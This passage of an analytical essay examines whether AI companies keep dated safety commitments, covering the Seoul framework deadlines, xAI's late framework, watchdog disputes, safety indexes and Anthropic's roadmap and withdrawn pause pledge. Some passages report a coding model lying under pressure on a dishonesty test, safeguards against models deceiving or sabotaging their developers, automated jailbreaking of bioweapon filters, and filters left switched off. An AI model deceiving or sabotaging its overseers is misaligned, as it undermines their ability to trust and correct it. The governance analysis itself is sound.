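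Four more companies signed later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page shows that officials were still adding names on February 7, 2025, three days before the deadline, so the original sixteen are the fairer test. Including the later four would hardly change the result. Magic and Nvidia have published frameworks, while 01.AI and MiniMax had not by December 2025.

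The share of companies that met the deadline is lower if their frameworks must also include capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need new safeguards. The frameworks from Cohere and Naver have none, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Excluding these two companies leaves seven of sixteen, or 44%. The Midas Project used a stricter standard and judged that only six companies had publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment.

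For some companies, the promise also required little new work. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their first frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page dates the company's first framework to May 17, 2024, four days before the governments announced the commitments. Six of the thirteen companies that still had to write a framework (46%) did so on time, and this rate is the better one for forecasting whether companies will keep a promise to do something new.

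The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to June 3, 2026, still found no framework from Mistral or Zhipu (now called Z.ai). By then the deadline had passed almost 16 months earlier, and the companies had originally had less than nine months to meet it.

### xAI's framework

xAI published something on the day of the deadline, but it was a draft that applied only to future models "not currently in development". Most of its thresholds were placeholders such as "X% (e.g. 15%)". In the draft, xAI (2025) planned to release an updated version "within three months", and xAI repeated this ten days later in a revised draft. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported that the company had missed the resulting date of May 10. The finished framework came out on August 20.

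The size of the overrun depends on the baseline:

| Promise | Planned | Actual | Schedule overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitment, May 21, 2024 | 265 days | 456 days | 72% |
| First draft, February 10, 2025 | 89 days | 191 days | 115% |
| Revised draft, February 20, 2025 | 89 days | 181 days | 103% |

These overruns are larger than the average for nuclear power plants, although the project was to produce a nine-page document. The work can't have taken six months, so xAI presumably gave it low priority. After missing one deadline, xAI set another that was too early.

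The finished version improved on the draft by covering xAI's current models, but it was weaker in other respects. The draft had eleven proposed thresholds, including several for whether a model seeks power or resists correction. xAI kept one of the eleven, a limit on dishonesty, and added a new one for questions about biological and chemical weapons. In the draft, the company said it "would immediately notify" the authorities of an imminent catastrophe, but in the final version it said it "may notify" them if it decides this is warranted. xAI fulfilled its Seoul promise late and delivered the draft's plan late and in a narrower form.

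### Disputes over individual models

The companies that made commitments in Seoul also promised to follow their frameworks. A framework's rules usually apply when a company releases a model with certain abilities, rather than on a calendar date, so the safeguard is due on the same day as the model. A company that needs more time can postpone the release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If it releases the model without the safeguard, only the safeguard is late.

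The Midas Project looks for such cases. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the project's findings from early 2026 on OpenAI, Google and xAI.

The xAI case is the clearest. xAI's August framework allowed it to deploy a model only if the model lied less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) introduced a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time. In *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, Drew credits another watchdog, AI Lab Watch, with noticing this.

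xAI's answer was that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general-purpose assistant, so the result didn't "pose serious concerns". But as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on LessWrong, points out, the rule made no exception for coding models. "Narrowed" fits best, because xAI in effect limited the rule to general-purpose models after it had published it. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit.

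OpenAI's first case is a dispute about wording. In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT-5.3-Codex* safety report describes it as the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity abilities, which it did as a precaution, without definitive evidence. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

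OpenAI replied that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the company had meant to require these safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI believes the model lacks this ability but has no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

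"Disputed in wording" is the most accurate description, because none of the five codes fits until someone decides what OpenAI had promised. Still, OpenAI explained its narrower reading only in the safety report released with the model, and its answer would be more convincing if it had corrected the framework before a model triggered the rule. The dispute returned in July 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported that experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same kind of safeguard for models it used internally on a large scale.

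On February 12, 2026, Google updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of its model for hard reasoning problems. The update scored 84.6% on a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new safety evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then added that Google had also run further tests. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google held that the improvement did not technically trigger the framework.

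A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. If so, the public documentation was seven days late, but the evaluations may have been on time. The dispute over whether Google owed any new evaluations is again about wording. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes an earlier gap of this kind, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report in 2025.

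The newest case has higher stakes because California can now fine the largest AI developers up to $1 million per violation if they fail to publish a safety framework or to follow it. The law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. In May, OpenAI published a framework to comply with it, promising to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself, and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it was complying with the law and pointed to the evaluations it had published under its older framework. The Midas Project notes that these don't cover loss of control, one of the four categories. As of mid-September, the right code was "unreported", since OpenAI could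 have assigned the tiers privately. If OpenAI publishes them later, the code becomes "late".

Companies write the frameworks that the law makes them follow, so they can also avoid violations by promising less. Gallagher says Anthropic published a separate, much thinner framework to comply with SB 53, leaving its more detailed safety policy voluntary.

We can't estimate from these cases how often companies break their rules, because the Midas Project searches for violations and nobody has counted the releases that caused no dispute. The group also advocates for stricter rules, although the companies' own documents support most of the facts it cites.

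### Safety indexes

Indexes cover more companies than the Midas Project's cases, but most don't grade whether a company kept its commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the text of twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would have scored 54%.

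Cohere therefore met the Seoul deadline with a document that contained very little of what the researchers were looking for. A forecast that a company will publish a framework on time is little help in predicting how much protection the framework will provide.

The low scores also help explain why audits so rarely record delays. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" where they would need to commit a company to act. An auditor can't say when such a promise was due or what would count as keeping it. Stelling and colleagues found that this vagueness makes it hard to determine whether companies have kept their commitments.

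The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the best-known index. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts used 37 indicators to grade nine companies in six areas.

| Company | Grade | Score out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
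| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

The grades combine how safe a company's practices are, how much it discloses and how well it has kept its promises. DeepSeek, for example, never signed the Seoul commitments, so its F can't reflect breaking them. The reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the reviewers disagreed. The report's written finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development at dangerous thresholds is more relevant to broken promises than the grades are.

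Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral complained that the index penalizes companies that release their models openly. Differences in disclosure may also bias the scores. The four lowest-scoring companies, Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek, did not answer the institute's survey. They may have worse practices, or the reviewers may have known less about them.

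The listings may be inaccurate even when a company answers the survey. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 fact sheet, *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024*, lists xAI's framework as "substantially implemented", based on the company's survey response. Less than three months earlier, xAI had broken the framework's limit on dishonesty. The fact sheet also lists Z.ai's framework as published, but METR's list and the institute's 2026 index contradict this.

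A promise with a date and a definite result is easier to audit. In October 2025, OpenAI signed an agreement with California's attorney general that let it restructure and gave it a year to add a nonprofit board director who did not also sit on the board of its for-profit company. OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on September 9, 2026, 48 days early. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's first year under the agreement, says the company met the minimum requirements but not the intent. Forecasting deadlines requires a record of whether each commitment was met on time, which can differ from a critic's grade. OpenAI met a deadline set by someone else, as in the student experiments, though appointing one director is an easy task.

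### Comparison with corporate emissions targets

The results of the Seoul deadline look similar to those that Jiang and colleagues found for corporate emissions targets.

| Outcome | Seoul frameworks (16 companies) | Emissions targets (1,041 firms) |
|---|---|---|
| Met | 56% | 61% |
| Late, narrowed or failed | 19% | 8% |
| No outcome published | 25% | 31% |

The similarity could easily be a coincidence. With only sixteen companies, 56% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 80%.

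The bottom row also means different things in the two columns, because a firm that stops reporting its emissions may still have reached its target, while a company that never published its promised framework has missed its deadline. Seven of the sixteen companies (44%) therefore missed the Seoul deadline or delivered less than they had promised. The estimate for emissions targets, after allowing for those that disappeared, was about 28%. AI companies did worse by this measure even though writing a policy is far easier than cutting emissions.

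The leading developers did better than the rest. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all published on time, and xAI was the only frontier company in the group that was late. Wang and colleagues found a similar divide in the White House study, where the same six companies averaged 74% and the other ten averaged 41%. A forecaster can be fairly confident that one of these six will publish a promised document on time, but much less confident that it will follow the document when a new model is ready, given the disputes over OpenAI's and Google's models.

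## Dated safety goals that companies set themselves

Under the Seoul commitments, each company had one deadline that outsiders could check. Anthropic has since set itself a dozen more in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, and it reports the outcome of each goal it closes. The record covers only eight months, but it is detailed enough to compare planned and actual dates, as researchers do for railways and dams.

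When Anthropic (2026) introduced the roadmap in February, it called the goals "ambitious, yet achievable" but not "hard commitments", and promised to grade its progress openly. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI blogger thezvi complains that neither these "public goals" nor the policy's so-called commitments are commitments. Anthropic argues that public dates push departments with different priorities to work together.

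### The seven closed goals

By October 19, 2026, Anthropic had closed seven goals. The table gives the first deadline it set for each.

| Goal | First deadline | What Anthropic reported | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch one to three ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | Two under way by April 2 | Met, or a day late |
| Internal report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | Finished March 29 | Met |
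| Secure research environment, Phase 1 | May 15, 2026 | Finished September 30, with little work on physical security | Late and narrowed |
| Policy roadmap | July 1, 2026 | Declared complete July 8 | Met, or a week late |
| Prototype for verifying model outputs | September 30, 2026 | Finished September 30, under a new name | Met |
| Upholding Claude's constitution | October 1, 2026 | Partly done, retired October 19 | Narrowed |
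| Automated red-teaming | January 1, 2027 | Finished October 6, 2026 | Met |

Some of these goals required only a decision or a document. For example, the goal of launching security projects required Anthropic to pick from a list of ideas that included continuous vetting of staff in high-risk jobs. It chose the secure research environment and the output-verification prototype, which then became goals with their own deadlines.

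The data-retention report covered how long Anthropic should keep customers' data to detect misuse. Anthropic also promised that within six weeks of finishing the report, it would either set a new goal or announce that it wouldn't. On May 5, six days before the deadline, it announced that it would not set one. It had started a major project on data retention, but thought that "other internal processes" would keep the work moving without a public date. That may be true, but it's an odd argument from a company that created the roadmap because public dates help. Outsiders now have no date by which to expect the improvements.

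Automated red-teaming was much harder. Red-teaming means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic already paid outsiders to find jailbreaks (ways to get past a model's safeguards), and it wanted an internal method at least as good as hundreds of those outsiders combined. It tested its new system on eight questions against each of three generations of its biological-weapons filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied it in the other. It took one or two days, while the human competitions had taken weeks or months. The original goal also covered chemical weapons, which Anthropic's summary of the test doesn't mention, so a strict grader might say Anthropic narrowed the goal.

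The output-verification prototype checks that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, which would make it harder for an attacker to tamper with a model unnoticed. Anthropic renamed the technique from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because it no longer thinks proof is the only way to get the assurance it wants. The change seems reasonable, though the new name also implies a weaker guarantee. Outsiders can examine some of the work in a research post on provable inference listed on Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page.

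### Two very different overruns

Six of the seven goals have a finishing date, so we can calculate their schedule overruns. For the policy roadmap, the table uses June 10, the date Anthropic published it.

| Goal | Planned days | Actual days | Schedule overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch security projects | 41 | 42 | 2% |
| Data-retention report | 41 | 38 | −7% |
| Secure environment, Phase 1 | 43 | 181 | 321% |
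| Policy roadmap | 132 | 111 | −16% |
| Output-verification prototype | 181 | 181 | 0% |
| Automated red-teaming | 316 | 229 | −28% |

The secure environment was only 138 days late, but its overrun was 321%, which would be extreme even for a nuclear power plant. The percentage is so high mainly because Anthropic had planned just 43 days for it. A 138-day delay to the red-teaming goal would have been an overrun of 44%.

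The ratio also doesn't show why the date moved. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed the project to focus on a broader set of security improvements.

The work also changed. Phase 1 was supposed to produce only an inventory of components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. By the end of September, Anthropic had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to measure lost productivity. It did more software work than planned and less on physical security. In May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future", so at least one of its forecasts was too pessimistic.

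The mean overrun for the six goals is 45%, about the same as the average for railways in the Muskrat Falls report. But the median goal finished about 4% early, and the six goals together took 782 days instead of the planned 754, an overrun of 4%. For a few short projects, the median or the total is a much better summary than the mean.

### Lenient and strict counts

Anthropic met five of the seven goals if we ignore the possible one-day delay in launching the security projects and the week between the policy deadline and Anthropic's announcement that it had met that deadline. If we count both as late, it met three.

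The strict count treats the policy goal as late, although only the announcement of its completion came after the deadline. Anthropic considers that its Advanced AI Framework, which it dated June 2026, fulfilled the goal. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* (2026) puts the framework's publication on June 10, three weeks before the deadline. Using that date raises the strict count to four. The security projects may also have been on time, since Anthropic said only that it had launched them "by" April 2. Five of seven therefore seems the fairest count.

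But the closed goals are biased toward early finishes. Three goals on the roadmap were due on January 1, 2027. Anthropic finished the red-teaming goal early, so it appears among the closed goals, while the other two were still open in October and don't appear. Any record that stops before the deadlines will include projects that finished early and omit those that will finish late. Counting only the goals that had fallen due by October 19 removes this bias.

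| Counting rule | All seven closed goals | The six due by October 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5 (71%) | 4 (67%) |
| Strict, using the policy document's publication date | 4 (57%) | 3 (50%) |
| Strict, using Anthropic's announcement | 3 (43%) | 2 (33%) |

These rates are close to those for corporate emissions targets (61% achieved) and the Seoul deadline (56% met), but the comparison is weak because there are so few goals. Five successes out of seven are compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 90%.

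A clearer difference is that Anthropic published an outcome for every goal that fell due, whereas 31% of the emissions targets disappeared. Anthropic also keeps the original wording and dates of closed goals online. It published the result of the constitution goal 18 days after the deadline.

### Stated confidence and results

Anthropic gave confidence ratings for some of the goals. It split the constitution goal into parts and rated them differently, which makes six predictions in all.

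| Prediction | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the data-retention report | High | Done early |
| Launch the security projects | High | Done, at most a day late |
| Alignment assessments, apart from interpretability | High | Fell short |
| Alignment assessments, interpretability | Moderate | Done, by Anthropic's account |
| Keep the constitution current and check training data against it | Moderate | Constitution kept current, routine checks stopped |
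| Automated red-teaming | Moderate | Done early |

Anthropic met two of the three goals it rated high confidence and two of the three it rated moderate confidence. Six results are far too few to judge its calibration, but they provide no evidence that the ratings were informative. Percentages, such as an 80% chance of finishing on time, would be easier to score.

The alignment assessments, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, went differently than Anthropic expected. It was less sure about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because these methods might take longer than a release schedule allows. But it reports that all its recent system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, include interpretability evidence. It fell short in testing its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models, although this was apparently part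 of the work it had been highly confident about. Anthropic had warned when it set the goal that its earlier tests of this kind were limited.

Anthropic ran the training-data checks on a representative sample, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped doing them routinely. A later check also found nothing. If the checks were redundant, stopping them was sensible, and a forecaster who codes this as a failure penalizes the company for learning that. But outsiders can't tell whether the checks found nothing because the data were fine or because the method was weak.

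### Signs of the planning fallacy

Anthropic's record shows few of the signs of misjudged planning suggested by the experiments on students and professionals. Of the six goals with a finishing date, it completed three early, one on the day and two late. It postponed the secure environment but met the new date, whereas xAI missed its first deadline and then a second.

Goals with longer planned durations didn't overrun more either. The longest one finished furthest ahead of schedule, and the worst overrun was on a goal planned to take only 43 days. This isn't a strong test, because planned duration is a poor measure of how much work a goal needs. Anthropic's largest security goal, which isn't due until July 2027, will be a better test. Anthropic doesn't publish a latest plausible date for any goal, so we can't tell from the record whether its worst-case estimates are too optimistic.

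This good record has at least two possible explanations besides unbiased planning. Anthropic knew that it would have to report the results, so it may have chosen dates with some slack. In an experiment described earlier, people who could earn money for a close prediction guessed too high. The second explanation is that the dates serve as deadlines as well as predictions. Students, too, met most of the deadlines that others set for them. Anthropic reports finishing both the secure environment and the output-verification prototype on September 30, the due date for both. This suggests that either the deadline determined when the teams stopped or September 30 is when someone checked.

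### The ability that arrived early

Anthropic had expected to meet most of its goals by the time its AI could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, which could be as soon as early 2027.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on November 10, 2026 that it had already met its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic made the announcement in an amendment to its prospectus, the document for investors ahead of a share sale. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold is met if AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if AI progress has doubled in speed, or the company expects it to, and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason.

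Doubling the speed of progress means making two years of normal progress in one. If more computing and better algorithms together normally bring a 9-fold improvement each year, a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

On the day of the announcement, three of Anthropic's safeguards were not due until 2027. These were its main security goal, automated investigations of attacks, and comprehensive monitoring of internal AI development. The company could meet all three deadlines and still have the safeguards later, relative to the ability, than it had planned. Schedule overrun doesn't measure this delay, because it compares a project only with its own planned dates.

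The mismatch may be smaller than it sounds, because Anthropic based its decision on the models it expects to build, not on what it has observed in current ones. Zinner notes that in a document dated a day earlier, Anthropic concluded, with uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. But the acceleration may have started earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed their early-warning threshold.

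A company can solve this problem by delaying the model until its safeguards are ready. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic postponed its latest model on November 30 to develop more protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January. Anthropic's policy doesn't require a delay when a roadmap goal is late, so forecasters can't assume the company will delay a model next time.

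### Who chooses and grades the goals

Anthropic sets its own safety goals and deadlines and decides whether it has met them. It also removes sensitive details from the public roadmap, though full-time employees, the board and a trust that helps oversee the company can read the full version. Anyone can read the policy framework and judge whether it meets the goal, but few outsiders can see the data-retention report or the secure environment.

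Some rules make it harder for Anthropic to hide a failure. The company must discuss changes to the roadmap and any missed goals in its periodic Risk Reports. It also plans to hire an outside reviewer about once a year, but only to check whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had published its results without checking whether the red-teaming system works as well as the company says.

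The trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, but according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), it had not done so for the August edition. METR reviewed the section on automated research, not the roadmap goals. An outside review is required only when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information important for judging the risk.

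Changes to a rule can also affect how punctual a company looks. Anthropic disclosed in its log of policy changes that in 2024 it finished a round of safety evaluations three days after the required three-month interval ended. It said the extra time had improved the evaluations, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The longer interval may have been good for quality, but it also made the next deadline easier to meet. In May 2026 Anthropic mistakenly listed the deadline for the secure environment as September 15 instead of September 30, and it didn't correct the date until July 29. A forecaster who had copied the typo would have recorded another delay of 15 days.

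The biggest limitation is that a list of goals for new safeguards doesn't cover failures of existing ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting meant for internal use disabled the filters and the logging. Anthropic later had an AI model search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk, including 757 from the company's own teams. This was a more serious problem than a late report on data retention, but it doesn't affect the count of goals met.

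### Goals set years ahead

Other companies have set dates for safety work, often with less detail. In May 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to have its first safety framework fully implemented by early 2025. It published a revised framework in February 2025, but that doesn't show that it had implemented the first one.

OpenAI set the best-known long-range safety goal in July 2023, when it created a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months into the four years. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that it never received the promised share.

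"Dropped" is the right code for the team and its computing budget. The research goal isn't due until July 2027, and former members of the team continued some of the work elsewhere. But the original plan included building an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human, and OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, eight months after the Superalignment project was due to finish. OpenAI will miss the July 2027 deadline unless it finds another route or builds the automated researcher sooner than planned.

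Outsiders could not have predicted this from a schedule overrun, because in May 2024 the project was less than a quarter of the way through its planned time and had no public milestones to miss. The computing budget was the most useful thing to track, since a team that gets much less computing than it was promised will probably fall behind, but outsiders couldn't see it until people who knew about it spoke up.

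In an April 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He didn't define "reliably" or "most", and "by 2027" could mean the beginning or the end of that year. Anthropic's system cards show that it now uses interpretability methods routinely, but they don't show how many problems those methods miss.

In the same essay, Amodei said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. This isn't identical to the 2027 goal, but it is close enough to suggest that 2027 was a target rather than the date he thought most likely. Treating the target as a forecast and adding a typical IT delay of 24% gives a date between about mid-2027 and August 2028, still well before 2030.

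## Optimism, incentives or changed priorities

Amodei may have set an early date for interpretability to motivate people while expecting the work to take longer. Other companies miss dates because they misjudge the work or because they change their minds about doing it. These causes need different remedies, but the schedule overrun looks the same in each case.

### Delusion, deception and changes of plan

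Flyvbjerg and colleagues call honest optimism "delusion". They blame it on the inside view and on anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees. In an experiment they describe, real-estate agents visited a house and read a booklet about it. The booklets were identical except for the listing price, which the researchers had raised or lowered by up to 11%. The price influenced the agents' valuations, but the agents insisted it hadn't. Planners who add a margin to a plan's date may likewise stay too close to that date.

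They use "deception" to mean strategic misrepresentation. It is more likely when the people making a promise know more than the people relying on it, have different goals from them, and don't expect anyone to blame them for the result.

Good feedback reduces delusion, and shared incentives reduce deception. Weather forecasters have both, so their forecasts are roughly unbiased. Small-business owners risk their own money but get little practice. A third of them feel certain they will succeed, although more than 80% of such ventures fail. Video game companies release games often enough to learn, yet they keep missing their release dates. Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the missed dates to a wish to keep customers from buying rivals' games, but they cite economic theory for this rather than release records.

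Unfamiliar work seems to cause large forecasting errors by itself. The Rand Corporation studied 44 chemical plants that used new processes and found that they cost more than twice their initial estimates. The same kinds of companies forecast the cost of ordinary plants more accurately, though their incentives were similar. Incentives may matter too, since railways overrun their budgets by about twice as much as roads. Rail promoters usually compete for grants, while road agencies tend to receive a block of money to divide up. In a study of inaccurate traffic forecasts, deliberate slanting was a stated cause for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. But planners also build more roads, so experience could explain some of the difference.

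By this reasoning, a company that releases a model every couple of months should be able to forecast its release dates well. If its forecasts are still consistently too early, incentives are a likely cause. A new kind of security system is more like the experimental chemical plants, and even a sincere company could badly misjudge how long it will take to build.

A third explanation is that the company learned something that made keeping its promise a bad idea, as OpenAI did when GPT-6.1 Astra failed its safety tests. But a company that dropped a promise for any other reason can also call the decision a sensible change of plan.

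### Selection among announcers

Public dates can be too early even if nobody is biased or dishonest. Suppose three developers would each need 24 months to build a data center. They estimate 18, 24 and 30 months, which is right on average. The customer hires the developer that estimated 18 months, and the project overruns its schedule by 33%.

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, prove a general version of this. If *X* is a project's true payoff and *Y* is the forecast, they assume that forecasts are right on average across all candidates:

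E(*Y* − *X*) = 0

But if a better forecast makes a project more likely to go ahead, then among the chosen projects:

E(*Y* − *X* | chosen) > 0

To see how large the effect could be, they took 461 road and rail projects that had competed for a place in a Swedish investment plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors, and had a simulated planner pick the 100 projects that seemed to offer the most benefit for their cost. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the chosen projects cost about 15% more than forecast. At 50%, the overrun was about 30%. The bias also grew when competition between projects was tougher.

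These overruns are as large as many real ones, so an average overrun doesn't prove that planners are optimistic or dishonest. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that deception happens but reject this evidence for it. Selection can't explain every overrun, because the psychology students who finished their theses late weren't selected for predicting early dates.

The simulation modeled costs and benefits, but the same argument should apply to dates whenever an early date helps an announcement beat competing ones. Customers may choose the developer with the earliest opening date, and journalists may give the most coverage to the boldest research goal. Speculative data center announcements are probably an extreme case.

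### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions, at least in their pure forms:

| Explanation | Private estimate | Error when nobody is watching | Promises most likely to slip | After a reminder of past delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest optimism | As early as the public date | Still too early | Long or unfamiliar work | The date moves a little, or further if planners apply the record to their plan |
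| Strategic misrepresentation | Later than the public date | Small | Those where an early date wins money and a miss costs little | The public date stays early unless a miss now carries a penalty |
| Selection | Same as the public date, but earlier than rivals' estimates | None on average, counting the plans that lost | Those that beat the most competitors | Little change, because planners' estimates are right on average |
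| Changed plan | Same as the public date at first, different later | No particular bias | Those whose cost or purpose changed | The company points to what changed |

The experiments by Buehler and colleagues support the first row. Students predicted they would finish earlier than they did, even though only the researchers heard their predictions. Recalling past delays improved their predictions much more when they had to apply those delays to the current task.

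### Anthropic's pause commitment

The hardest case to classify is a promise that Anthropic withdrew. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed a danger threshold if the required safeguards were in place, and committed it to pausing if they couldn't be ready in time. Version 3.0 (2026), which took effect on February 24, removed that commitment. It kept the existing protections but turned many of the stricter ones into recommendations for the whole industry.

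Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses and the others don't, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen".

In its announcement, Anthropic gave three further reasons:

- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.
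- **Politics.** Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and the climate had turned against regulation.
- **Feasibility.** One company might be unable to meet the highest security requirements alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes the strictest standard as "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also pointed to incentives. In GovAI's summary of his argument, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very burdensome safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure, but he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgments.

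GovAI's analysts disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They think it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain a promise it won't fulfill. They are less worried than others about the loss of the pause commitment, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and partly because the old policy had an escape clause for when competitors didn't adopt similar safeguards. Still, they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

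Zvi Mowshowitz is much more critical. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break the promise, but argues that people had relied on it. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. In a second post, Mowshowitz objects that nothing in the new policy automatically blocks a release. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead or all its competitors have strong safeguards. He points out that this leaves out the most likely case, in which a close competitor has weaker safeguards.

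All four explanations fit to some extent. Anthropic seems to have been sincerely optimistic about governments, which it had hoped would help by the time its models reached the higher thresholds. One employee, Sam Bowman, said the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like".

Incentives could also explain the change, because the promise Anthropic dropped was the one that could have halted its main business. But a company that sincerely thought pausing alone would do no good would have dropped the same promise. Selection may have played a part too. Another employee, Drake Thomas, acknowledged that the old policy helped somewhat to recruit people worried about safety. If such people choose the employer with the strongest promises, they will tend to join a company that has promised too much, whether or not the company was sincere.

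Ambiguous tests and slow governments were partly new information, but competition between AI companies was not, which weakens the case that this was a reasonable change of plan. The timing also weakens that case. The research threshold in version 3.0 was based on the highest one in the old policy, and by November 2026 Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated research. The company may therefore have withdrawn the promise less than nine months before it would have had to keep it.

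### Predicting a withdrawn promise

A reference class of late projects could not have predicted this, because the pause commitment had no planned duration to add an uplift to. Corporate emissions targets are a closer match because many of them disappeared, but meeting one rarely requires a firm to stop its main business, as a pause would.

Thezvi quotes a rougher outside view from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who could recall only one exception to a pattern of AI companies promising an expensive safety measure and backing out when the time came to carry it out. Like the curriculum expert's forecast, this relies on memory, and a critic may remember broken promises best. Anthropic did activate its ASL-3 protections, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, in May 2025. But that same month it narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the risks in question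 didn't require protection against them.

For an undated promise, the useful quantity is the chance that the company withdraws it in a given year:

Chance of lasting *n* years = (1 − yearly chance of withdrawal)^*n*

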